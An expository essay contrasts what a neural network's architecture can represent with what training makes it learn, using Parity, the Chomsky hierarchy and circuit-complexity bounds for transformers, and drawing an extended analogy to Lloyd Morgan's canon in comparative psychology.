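# Expressive Capacity and Learned Capacity in Ranking What a Neural Network Can Do

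## What a network could do, what it has learned, and what it does

Parity is the task of saying whether a string of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The string 1011 contains three, so the answer is "odd". Flipping any bit reverses the answer, but a very simple machine can still do the task. It has two internal states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts at even, reads the string from left to right, and switches state at each 1. On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd. The same two states are enough for a string of a million bits.

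Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have an uneven record on Parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a transformer, the type of network that underlies large language models, whose internal settings were worked out by hand so that it gives the right answer at every length. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of the same depth on examples, none learned a working solution. The recurrent network, an older and simpler type, does learn the task. In the experiments reported in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022), the best recurrent network scored 100 percent on strings longer than any in training, while the best transformer scored 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel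 and Tomlinson, 2026) reports small transformers that could not fit even their own training examples.

Whether a transformer "can do" Parity therefore depends on what one means by "can". Sorting out the meanings takes some vocabulary.

### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and another adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The architecture is the fixed part of the design, which includes the layers, connections and operations but not the values of the weights.

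A small network for three-bit Parity, based on a design that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986, shows the difference. Three units each add up the three input bits. The first outputs 1 if the total exceeds 0.5, the second if it exceeds 1.5, and the third if it exceeds 2.5; otherwise they output 0. A last unit takes the first output, subtracts the second, adds the third, and outputs 1 ("odd") if the result exceeds 0.5. If the input has two 1s, the result is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the network outputs 0 ("even"). If it has three, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the network outputs 1. If the wiring stays the same but the last unit's weights change from 1, −1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, the network computes a majority vote, outputting 1 exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1. One architecture can thus compute many functions, and its expressive capacity is the set of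 all functions it computes under some setting of its weights.

Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Gradient training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and sums up its errors in a single number, the loss L. For each weight w it works out how fast L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

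Here η is the step size, and the procedure repeats this step many times. Hard thresholds like those above have zero slope almost everywhere, so trainable networks use functions with a usable slope, often one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights. Gradient training cannot search every possible setting of the weights, as Delétang and colleagues point out, so it can miss a solution that the architecture can represent.

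A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write it as two equations:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) and y_t = g(h_t)

The new state h_t depends on the old state and the current symbol x_t, and the answer y_t depends on the state. The same f applies at every step. The two-state machine for Parity has this form, where h is either "even" or "odd".

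A transformer takes in the whole string at once. It turns each symbol into a list of numbers, a vector, and adds a positional encoding, a signal that tells the network where the symbol stands. Without some such signal, attention over the whole string would treat it as an unordered heap. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer the operation called attention moves information between positions. Position i computes a score s_ij for every position j by comparing their vectors, converts the scores into shares that sum to one,

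a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

and takes an average of vectors computed at those positions, weighted by the shares. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately.

Averaging suits tasks such as majority vote, because an equal average over the bits gives the fraction of 1s. Parity is harder to compute this way, because flipping one bit in a string of 1,000 reverses the answer but changes the average by only 0.001. The transformer also has no running state to update, and its number of layers stays the same as the string grows.

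### Three claims about Parity

T_θ denotes a transformer with weights θ. The expressive claim is that there is a single θ for which T_θ gives the right answer on every string of every length. The 1986 design does not meet that standard, because it needs n first-layer units for n bits, so each length requires a different network. A single construction, with a proof that it works, establishes the expressive claim. Failed training runs cannot refute it. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that where an architecture failed in their experiments, suitable weights may still exist that their training did not find.

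The learned claim is that a network with the weights it got from training on strings of up to N bits is also right on strings longer than N. Whether this is true can depend on the examples, the starting weights and the step size as well as on the architecture. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, argue that knowing some weights work tells us little about whether training can reach them. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, list three possible causes of a disappointing training run: a model so large that it merely fits its training data, a loss with so many ridges and dips that small steps never reach the lowest point, or an architecture with no suitable weights at all, which is the only one of the three that is a lack of expressive capacity.

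If training has produced weights that give correct answers at every length, those weights prove the expressive claim. But a proof of the expressive claim doesn't show that training has produced such weights.

The exercised claim is that a particular computation produced a particular output on a single occasion. Given 1011, a network might answer "odd" because it tracked the count through four steps or because training had stored the answer for that string, and the output would be the same single bit either way.

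*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) describes recurrent networks that had learned something their answers didn't show. The networks fitted strings of up to 32 symbols by a shortcut and failed on longer ones. The shortcut ran through one pathway, which adds a signal from each incoming symbol to the hidden state. Setting that pathway's weights to zero, with no further training, restored exact answers on long inputs in 18 of 20 runs, across Parity and three harder tasks. In those runs, training had evidently built the correct machine, but the shortcut corrupted its output. The remaining weights all came from the original training, which is a reason to reject the objection that a network minus a pathway is a different network and that the original never had the ability. An examiner who looked only at the original network's wrong answers would have missed something it had learned.

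### Formal languages and the memory they need

Parity belongs to a large family of tasks that mathematicians have sorted by difficulty. A formal language is any set of strings over a finite alphabet of symbols (Fitch and Friederici, 2012, *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*). Bit strings with an odd number of 1s form one such language. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. The Chomsky hierarchy, which dates back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in 1956, arranges languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Each level includes all the levels below it.

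| Level, from the lowest | Machine | Memory | Example set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | Bit strings with an odd number of 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | States plus an unlimited stack, open only at the top | Some number of a's, then equally many b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States plus a tape of limited length, open anywhere | Any string followed by its own copy: abbabb |
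| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

A finite-state automaton cannot check whether a string has equal numbers of a's and b's, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of a's. A machine with a stack can do this by adding an item for each a and removing one for each b. Fitch and Friederici compare the stack to a pile of cafeteria trays, where only the top one is within reach. This machine cannot check whether the second half of a string copies the first, because the stack returns symbols in reverse order, leaving the letter the machine needs first at the bottom. A machine with a tape that it can read at any point can make this check.

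The Dyck languages, sets of correctly nested bracket strings, are also context-free. Dyck-1 has a single type of bracket, and a running count of open brackets is enough to check it. Dyck-2 has two types, and counting is not enough to check it, because ([]) is correct and ([)] is not, though both contain the same brackets. The machine also has to store the order in which the brackets opened.

A neural network's rank in the Chomsky hierarchy depends on whether one is ranking what it could compute in principle or what it has learned to do. In principle, quite simple recurrent networks equal a Turing machine, the top of the hierarchy, but this result assumes unlimited numerical precision and unlimited steps. Fitch and Friederici noted in 2012 that getting such networks to do in practice what they could do in theory had proved difficult or impossible. When Delétang and colleagues trained simple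 recurrent networks on 15 tasks, the networks generalized only on tasks at the regular level. The same architecture therefore ranks at the top by expressive capacity and at the bottom by what it learned in those experiments. Transformers fit the hierarchy badly even when ranked by what they learned. In the same study, they failed Parity, a regular task, but passed a sorting task from the context-sensitive level.

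### Why researchers test on longer strings

No finite set of examples singles out one rule. Delétang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. There are 2,046 bit strings of one to ten bits, and a table with 2,046 entries can answer Parity correctly for all of them but has no entry for longer strings. A more compact network, built like the 1986 design, compares the number of 1s with each number from 1 to 10. It is also right on all of these strings, but it answers "even" whenever there are more than ten 1s. Nobody could tell the table or the network from the two-state machine by their answers on strings of up to ten bits.

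Length generalization, correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, is the usual way to tell learned capacity from expressive capacity. It suits claims about expressive capacity because they cover inputs of all lengths. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Delétang and colleagues trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500.

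An experiment by van Rossem and Saxe shows why scores on the training lengths are not enough to tell what a network has learned. They trained a recurrent network on every Parity string up to length 10 and tracked its hidden states. At first the states formed a branching tree with a separate state for each string, in effect a lookup table. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states that required the same outputs for every continuation began to merge. Once merging had left a closed, finite set of states, the loss on long strings also dropped, and it stayed near zero on strings of up to 10,000 bits. With too few examples or starting weights that were too large, merging did not produce such a set. Those networks fitted their training strings just as well but did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits.

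Still, every test stops at some length. A network that is correct on strings of up to 500 bits and wrong on longer ones would pass the test used by Delétang and colleagues, who concede that they cannot strictly claim success at arbitrary length without extracting the machine inside the network. Failure on very long strings is not conclusive either. Some of their successful networks lost a little accuracy as strings grew, which the researchers attributed to small numerical errors accumulating in an otherwise correct procedure.

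Passing a test also doesn't fully establish what the network does. When the same researchers looked inside a recurrent network that had learned Parity, they found four clusters of hidden states, although two would have been enough. The network was tracking the last symbol as well as the running answer, which could not be seen from its outputs.

### Morgan's canon

Inferring a hidden mechanism from visible behaviour is an old problem in the study of animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan imagined a chronometer that studies other timepieces but cannot open them. It knows only its own mainspring, so it would suppose that a clock driven by falling weights had a mainspring too. Morgan's rule, now known as Morgan's canon, forbids interpreting an action "as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret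 it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale".

Applying the rule to a neural network requires deciding what counts as the faculty and what as its exercise. The candidates are the computations its architecture could represent, those it learned in training, and the one it ran on the given occasion. The same network's ranking on Parity can differ depending on which of these is used.

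## What Morgan's canon ranks

Morgan worded his canon in two ways, first writing in 1894 of the exercise of higher and lower faculties. By 1903 he thought "faculty" an unfortunate word, since it might remind readers of an older psychology that divided the mind into separate, self-governing powers. For those readers he added a second version, under which nobody may interpret an animal's activity "in terms of higher psychological processes" if processes lower in "the scale of psychological evolution and development" can fairly explain it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, compared four editions and found that the paragraph containing this restatement was the only change to the pages on the canon after the first edition.

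A faculty is something an animal has even while it is asleep, whereas a process happens at a particular time. The word "exercise" in the 1894 wording connects the two, because an action is evidence of a faculty only if the animal used that faculty to produce it. The 1903 wording drops the faculty and refers only to processes. In the same paragraph, Morgan added that the canon "by no means excludes" explaining a particular activity by higher processes if there is already independent evidence that they occur in the animal. That evidence has to come from some other occasion on which the higher process occurred.

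### Having a faculty and using it

Morgan distinguished having a faculty from using it most clearly when he answered the complaint that his canon was ungenerous to animals. According to the complaint, decent people don't impute a low motive to a neighbour when a higher one may explain the deed, and they should treat a dog no worse. Morgan replied that this assumes what is in dispute. We have good grounds for believing that the neighbour has both kinds of motive, and we doubt only which one moved him. If we had equally good grounds for believing that an animal had both higher and lower faculties, "the scientific problem would have been solved", and which of the two produced a particular action would be a matter "of comparatively little general moment".

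So although the canon refers to the exercise of a faculty, it was meant to help settle which faculties an animal has. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, makes the related point that Morgan used "action" to mean a type of action, such as the display in which some birds feign a broken wing to lead a predator away from the nest, rather than a single performance by one bird.

However, all the evidence comes from particular performances, and an animal can have an ability without using it. Morgan reprinted an example of this that Alexander Hill had described in *Nature* in 1903. Peter, a fox terrier, had learned to open a box by lifting a wooden latch with his nose, and did so whenever he found it shut, although it never held food. One morning, after Peter had gone without supper, the box stood in a yard with a hot grilled bone inside and nobody near it. Peter smelled the bone, ducked his head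 as if to lift the latch, stopped, and pushed at the box instead. After another attempt he gave up. After a twelve-mile run and a rest, he went straight to the box, lifted the latch and took the bone. A second trial two weeks later went much the same way.

Hill concluded that Peter knew how to open the box and knew that it held meat, but had not connected the two by reasoning. Hill also thought that the strong smell had drawn the dog's attention away from the latch, and distraction alone might explain the failures. Under either explanation, the failures did not show that Peter lacked the skill. Nor was his success later in the day evidence of reasoning, since the sight of the latch had always been enough to prompt him to open it.

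### Tony and the garden gate

Morgan's own example of a lower process concerned another fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched this habit develop from an accident, though a passer-by would have thought Tony understood latches. Tony had been running up and down the low wall beside the gate for three or four minutes, putting his head between the railings to look at the road. He took no special interest in the gate, though he had often gone out through it. Then he happened to put his head under the latch, which lifted. He drew back and began looking out somewhere else, then noticed the gate swinging open and bolted out. From then on, Morgan waited for Tony to lift the latch himself. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before the dog went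 to the right place without fumbling.

Two explanations fit the finished trick. Tony may have learned from experience that looking out at that spot led to the road, which Morgan counted as intelligence. Or he may have grasped that lifting the latch was a means of opening the gate, which Morgan counted as reason. Morgan cited the canon and chose intelligence. He hardly needed the canon, because Tony had kept poking his head through the wrong gaps for a dozen outings, which a dog that understood the latch would not have done.

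Morgan later told the story more cautiously in *The Animal Mind*. In the earlier account Tony had not even seemed to be trying to get out, but in the later one he was trying to get into the road and discovered how only by chance. Morgan now used the story mainly to argue that watching an animal once, however carefully, is not enough to interpret what it does.

One of Morgan's students, Edward Shellard, described a case with the same outcome but even less understanding behind it. A staghound shut out of its yard scratched at the whole door, from the top downwards, until a paw struck the handle. After about three years, the dog was no quicker than when Shellard first noticed the habit. Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats, which Morgan also discussed, tested learning by accident more directly. Thorndike shut hungry cats in small cages that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a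 lever. For some cats, he opened the door whenever they licked or scratched themselves. Licking has no mechanical connection with a door, so the cats had no mechanism to understand. They still learned to do it, and the lick gradually shrank to a trace of the original movement.

Morgan relied more on the canon in the case of a Maltese terrier whose owners had taught it to walk round a long dining table on its hind legs for some dessert. The dog took to dropping on all fours once it was out of sight behind the table, running round the far end, and rising again before it came back into view. Morgan sketched how it could have learned, by getting dessert on some rounds and not on others, that walking on two legs at the start and finish was enough. He had watched Tony learn, but nobody had recorded how the terrier learned, and he admitted that he did not know the actual stages. He preferred this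 possible history to deception as an explanation because it did not require the dog to think "they suppose I am on two legs".

### The scale

According to Steward, Morgan's scale has instinct at the bottom, reason at the top, and between them intelligence, which George Romanes had not treated as a separate category. All three are psychological, so it is a mistake to read the canon as a preference for neurophysiological or biochemical explanations over psychological ones.

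L. T. Hobhouse, whose *Mind in Evolution* Morgan answered in his revised edition, thought the boundary between intelligence and reason was arbitrary. A horse that lifts a latch has found out what to do, but we say it does not reason. We say a man does reason if he explains how pressing the latch at one point lifts it at another. But a physicist might object that the man knows nothing about the latch until he sees that it is a lever, and a metaphysician might find the physicist's understanding incomplete too. On Hobhouse's view, people who reserve reason for humans have merely picked a grade of analysis and called it reason. Morgan answered that the horse showed no sign of analysis of any grade, and he quoted Hobhouse's own reports that nearly all his animals showed no grasp of how or why their actions worked. This is a fair reply about the horse, but it doesn't settle where reason begins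 in animals that do show some analysis.

Morgan also compared three ways of placing a whole animal on such a scale. Under the "method of levels" a dog has as much of the lowest faculty as a human, somewhat less of the middle one and none of the highest. Under "uniform reduction" the dog has all three, each scaled down by the same proportion. Under the "method of variation" each faculty varies separately, so the dog might surpass a human in the lowest while falling short in the others. Morgan expected variation to be nearest the truth, because natural selection would develop whichever faculties helped a species in its own circumstances.

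If Morgan was right, an animal has no single place on the scale, because it can have a different amount of each faculty. The canon therefore ranks faculties and leaves open whether one species stands above another. One of the two imaginary animals in Morgan's diagram has none of the highest faculty. He defended this against critics who held that every simpler ancestor must have the higher faculty, at least in rudimentary form. He argued that higher faculties could evolve from lower ones and that an animal might belong to a stage before that had happened.

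### What later readers mean by "lower"

Most later readers have taken "lower" to mean "simpler". Thomas traces this reading to the late nineteenth century and blames E. G. Boring's history of psychology, first published in 1929, for misleading many animal psychologists. Morgan denied that simplicity was the test. He wrote that explaining an animal's behaviour by reason is often simpler than explaining it by a long history of trial and accident, just as a sudden rift in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion by the river.

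Simplicity can also mean several things. On one reading, the simplest explanation is the one with the fewest mental processes. Thomas applied this reading to an experiment in which he and a colleague had given rats problems where the correct choice was the odd one out. The rats might have learned how to learn such problems, using the outcome of the first trial of a new problem to guide them on the second. Or they might have acquired the concept of oddity. By Thomas's count, learning to learn required three components of memory, and the concept required the same three plus one more. But he thought there was a better way to choose, which didn't require counting components. A rat with the concept should beat chance on the first trial of a new problem, before it has had any feedback, while a rat that has learned how to learn need only do so from the second trial on. The evidence supported learning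 to learn and not the concept.

Counting evolutionary changes instead can reverse the verdict. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some respect and that a sophisticated mechanism produces the behaviour in humans. If chimpanzees have the same mechanism, it may have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If they rely on something less sophisticated, two mechanisms may have had to evolve independently. The explanation that gives chimpanzees the higher process then requires fewer evolutionary changes. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, credits this point to the philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal.

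Many researchers instead rank associative learning, the forming of links between events or between an action and its result, below "cognitive" processes such as reasoning about means and ends. This ranking fits Tony's case reasonably well. But Fitzpatrick cites Randy Gallistel, who argues that standard models of association fail to explain even ordinary conditioning experiments, and that richer models of information processing do better. If Gallistel is right, associative learning explains much less than defenders of this ranking have assumed.

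The canon can also guard against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to animals, if "lower" is taken to mean roughly "less like us". Researchers need such a guard. In 1886 Morgan complained about a report that an orangutan, in untying three knots in a rope, had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Fitzpatrick and Goodrich relate in *Building a science of animal minds* that he objected that the untying was a fact but the recognising was an inference, which another witness might not have drawn. But Thomas doubts that Morgan meant to ban anthropomorphism, because Morgan held that psychologists are in the position of his chronometer, so some human colouring was unavoidable.

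### An argument from evolution

Philosophers have generally thought Morgan's own argument for the canon fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They find a good argument in Morgan based on two assumptions, that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

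1. An animal that has the higher faculty also has the lower one.
2. The choice is therefore between an animal with the lower faculty alone and an animal with both.
3. The lower faculty is enough to produce the behaviour in question.
4. An animal with the lower faculty alone would therefore show this behaviour anyway, and the higher faculty would add nothing to it.
5. A new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.
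6. This behaviour therefore gives no reason to think that the higher faculty evolved in this animal's ancestors.

Morgan's text supports both assumptions. In his last chapter he wrote that a human being "is not rational in place of being intelligent" but is both. He also expected evolution to develop the faculties that give "decisive advantage in the struggle for existence".

The argument is better than a bare appeal to simplicity because it explains why the two hypotheses are unequal. Both include the lower faculty, so only the higher one needs further support. But the argument has gaps. Step 4 assumes that the higher faculty would not have the advantage of producing the same behaviour faster or more efficiently. Step 5 leaves out faculties that arise as side effects of something else. Even if step 6 holds, the animal may still have the higher faculty, which might have evolved because it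 helped with a different behaviour. Morgan's 1903 proviso covers that possibility, since the different behaviour could provide the independent evidence. Clatterbuck and Sober aim to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's larger framework, not to defend it or the canon.

The two assumptions also suggest a way to define "higher" without listing faculties. An animal that acquires a higher faculty can still do everything the lower one allowed, and it gains something useful. If the gain is always a new kind of behaviour, the higher faculty is the one that supports the wider range of behaviour. This definition doesn't distinguish the faculties if the gain is only speed or efficiency, because both then support the same range.

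### Whether to prefer the lower explanation

A general preference for lower explanations needs an agreed scale and a reason to favour its lower end. Thomas finds no agreed scale. Morgan implied one by the order of his chapters, Romanes drew up another, and Thomas himself published a third with precise definitions, but none won general acceptance. He argues that the canon in its strict sense will not be useful until one does. He would still apply its spirit where people agree on the order, as they do in placing rote association below the learning of concepts.

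Fitzpatrick sets aside the problem of the scale and criticises the preference for lower explanations. He distinguishes four principles that share the canon's name. The "Prohibitive Canon" of the behaviourists rules out all mental explanations of animal behaviour. Under the "Conservative Canon", researchers should by default accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Under the weaker "Restraining Canon", they should not accept a higher explanation while a lower one remains available, but they need not accept the lower one either. The "Cautionary Canon" is only a warning to students about past mistakes.

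Fitzpatrick notes that Morgan moved between the conservative and the restraining versions. The last page of the *Introduction* shows how easily that can happen. Morgan denies there that animals have reason because the evidence for it "is not, in my opinion, sufficient". But insufficient evidence justifies only withholding judgement, unless something else counts against reason, as slow progress did in Tony's case.

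Fitzpatrick's main objection to the conservative version is that data which fit both explanations equally well give no ground for accepting either. Defaulting to the lower one also lowers the risk of crediting animals with too much only by raising the risk of crediting them with too little. He cites Karl von Frisch, who spent decades establishing that honeybees tell one another where to find food. Throughout that time, a less sophisticated explanation was that bees merely follow the scent on returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have made the discovery if he had accepted that explanation at the outset.

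The restraining version avoids this trouble, but it puts the burden of proof only on higher explanations. Fitzpatrick would replace it with a symmetrical rule he calls "Evidentialism", which accepts an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, higher or lower. Steward also prefers this rule. The evidence includes more than behaviour. Fitzpatrick grants that what is known about a species can make a lower explanation more probable from the start, and he thinks that fruit flies, with their tiny brains, probably can't reason about their own mental states.

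That concession brings him close to those who defend a limited use of the canon. The entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers such a defence, citing Cecilia Heyes's 2012 paper on associative learning. Nearly all vertebrates learn by association, and so do some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. A researcher who knows that a species learns this way should rule out association as an explanation before inferring something more sophisticated, such as an understanding of causes. In this use, the lower explanation is initially favoured because independent evidence shows that the animal has the lower process, and its place on a scale gives it no further support. An evidentialist could accept the same advice, so the remaining disagreement is largely over whether to keep calling it Morgan's canon.

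Much of the criticism concerns what comparative psychologists do with the canon, but until recently few people had asked them. In 2025 Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina published a qualitative survey of how more than 200 of them understand the canon and the distinction between associative and cognitive processes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most treat the canon as a principle of parsimony, the reading that Morgan had rejected. But they do not appear to think that it draws a line between associative and cognitive processes, although the published literature often presents it that way. They still value the canon and apply it flexibly. This gives some support to Fitzpatrick's suspicion that many who state the conservative version do not follow it, but the survey cannot test this directly because it records only what researchers say about their practice.

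## Proofs of what an architecture can represent

An expressivity proof settles whether an architecture has suitable weights for a task, and it does so without any training. A lower bound on the architecture's power specifies such weights and shows that they give the right answer on every input. An upper bound shows that every setting of the weights goes wrong somewhere. If T_θ(w) is the network's answer to string w and f(w) is the right answer, the two claims are:

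lower bound: there is a θ such that T_θ(w) = f(w) for every w

upper bound: for every θ there is a w such that T_θ(w) ≠ f(w)

Upper bounds are usually harder to prove, because nobody can check every possible set of weights one at a time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses neural networks to illustrate this in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. To prove that P differs from NP, he writes, one would have to show that every possible set of weights fails at a problem like finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and then do the same for every other efficient algorithm. Proofs of upper bounds for transformers avoid this difficulty by showing that a simpler, better understood machine can imitate any transformer, whatever its weights, so no transformer can compute anything that machine cannot.

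### A transformer built by hand for Parity

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for Parity gives a lower bound on what the architecture can represent. It has two layers, and each position carries a vector of nine numbers. The 1986 design for Parity had one unit for each possible number of 1s in the string. The transformer uses its positions in place of those units, and position i tests whether the string contains exactly i 1s.

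An extra start symbol occupies position 0, so 1011 fills positions 1 to 4 and the number of positions, n, is 5. The number of 1s, k, is 3. The positional encoding gives each position i two values, the fraction i/n and either +1 if i is even or −1 if i is odd.

In the first layer all attention scores are equal, so every position receives a plain average over the whole input. The average of the 1s is k/n, here 3/5. Every position also receives 1/n, because exactly one of the n positions holds the start symbol. The small network at position i then computes

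[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

which equals 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. For 1011, position 3 gets the value 1/5 and the others get 0. The input now has one marked position, and its index is the number of 1s.

The network must still determine whether the marked position is odd or even. The second layer has two attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side. At the start symbol, one head gives larger shares to odd positions and the other to even positions. A constant c, which can be any positive number, sets how unequal the shares are. With c = 1, the shares are as follows.

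| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share from the "odd" head | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.056 |
| Share from the "even" head | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.306 |

The "odd" head averages the marks to 0.416 × 0.2 = 0.083, and the "even" head averages them to 0.041 × 0.2 = 0.008. The network subtracts the second average from the first to get s = 0.075. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = 0.519, which means "odd" because it is above one half. A mark on an even position would have made s negative.

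One worked example proves nothing about other strings, so the proof needs a formula for s. When n is even, it is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

which is positive exactly when k is odd. The formula for odd n is messier but has the same sign. Chiang and Cholak also implemented the network and found no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but this was only a check, since the algebra already covers every length.

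The algebra must also cover edge cases. The main formula in the later construction in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) works only for strings with at least one 1. The network therefore also computes 1/(2n) minus the average of the bits, which is positive only if there are no 1s. Its third layer outputs the larger of this value and the main formula's value.

Chiang and Cholak's positional encoding includes the fraction i/n and an alternating signal that separates odd positions from even ones. Neither depends on which bits the string contains, so the network still has to count the 1s. One could object that the alternating signal puts part of the solution into the encoding. Chiang and Cholak reply that this signal is a cosine wave, as in standard encodings, though with a shorter period. They admit that i/n is not standard, but it is very easy to compute.

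The network is always right, but on long strings its output is barely on the correct side of one half. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the difference is about 0.0000004. Michael Hahn had proved in 2020 that, in a broad class of transformers, changing one symbol changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. This limits their confidence on Parity but does not prevent them from computing it. Layer normalization, which many transformers include, can remove even that limit, because it rescales each vector to a standard size and can make a tiny s arbitrarily large. This works at every length only if the rescaling omits a small constant that practical implementations add for numerical stability. Chiang and Cholak concluded that confidence is a poor measure of expressive capacity.

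### Recurrent networks with and without unlimited precision

The construction needs numbers precise enough to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, and longer strings require more digits. Proofs about recurrent networks depend on precision even more. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can match a Turing machine. Their proof stores a stack of symbols in a single number. One version writes the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. To add a symbol, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. Starting from an empty stack at 0, storing a 1 gives 0.75, and storing a 0 on top of it gives 0.75/4 + 0.25 = 0.4375. The top symbol is a 1 if the number is above one half. To remove the symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit. Two such stacks represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each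 side of the machine's current position.

Each stored symbol takes two binary digits, so a 16-bit fraction has room for only eight symbols. This is why the proof needs unlimited precision. It also needs unlimited time, because a Turing machine may take far more steps than its input has symbols, so the network must keep running after the input ends.

With a fixed number of digits, a recurrent network has finitely many states, so it is strictly a finite-state automaton. This limit is weak, since a hundred 16-bit numbers allow 2^1600 states. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav drew a more useful distinction among recurrent networks that have finite precision and take one step per symbol. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory cell, can add 1 to the cell for each a and subtract 1 for each b, which is enough to check strings like aaabbb. Simple recurrent networks that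 confine every value to a fixed range have no such counter, because large counts end up so close together that the available digits can't separate them. Both theorems are correct under their own assumptions, but those of the second are much closer to the conditions of a network that runs on an actual computer and reads each symbol once.

### Why a threshold circuit can imitate a transformer

The best-known upper bounds for transformers come from the theory of circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each computing a simple function of bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three classes below, size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

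The smallest class is AC0, which allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs but keeps the depth fixed. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that neither Parity nor Majority, the majority vote, is in AC0. TC0 also keeps the depth fixed but has gates that test whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. The 1986 design is a circuit of this kind, with n + 1 gates and a depth of two, so Parity is in TC0. NC1 uses gates with at most two inputs and lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. An NC1 circuit can compute Parity by finding the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of results, and so on. For 1,000 bits, this takes ten rounds. Every AC0 problem is in TC0, and every TC0 problem is in NC1.

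Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that, on an input of n symbols, every number in the transformer has at most c·log n bits for some constant c. That is enough bits for one position to point to another, but far too few to hold the whole input.

1. A function of c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, because 2^(c·log n) = n^c. A circuit of depth three can therefore store the function as a lookup table of manageable size, whatever the function is.
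2. The starting vector at each position depends only on the symbol and the position, so a table supplies it.
3. The attention score s_ij depends on two vectors, which together have 2c·log n bits. A larger table supplies each score, and the tables for all pairs of positions work at the same time.
4. Attention also adds up n numbers. Together these have about n·c·log n bits, too many for any table of manageable size, but threshold gates can add them approximately in a fixed depth, d_⊕.
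5. The remaining steps, dividing by the total and applying the small network at each position, again involve few enough bits for tables.
6. The circuit repeats steps 3 to 5 for each layer.

The circuit for a transformer with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2d_⊕)·d. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so the circuits belong to TC0.

One proof can cover every setting of the weights because its tables can hold any function, so it doesn't matter which functions the weights produce. But allowing any function may also make the bound loose. Merrill and Sabharwal did not establish whether transformers can do everything in TC0, and Altabaa and colleagues cite a later proof that transformers with fixed precision cannot.

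A circuit family may have unrelated circuits for different input lengths, so it could "solve" problems that no algorithm solves by having the right answer for each length built in. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem excludes such families by showing that a Turing machine with very little memory can write out every circuit in the family they use. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to transformers with far more precision than is practical.

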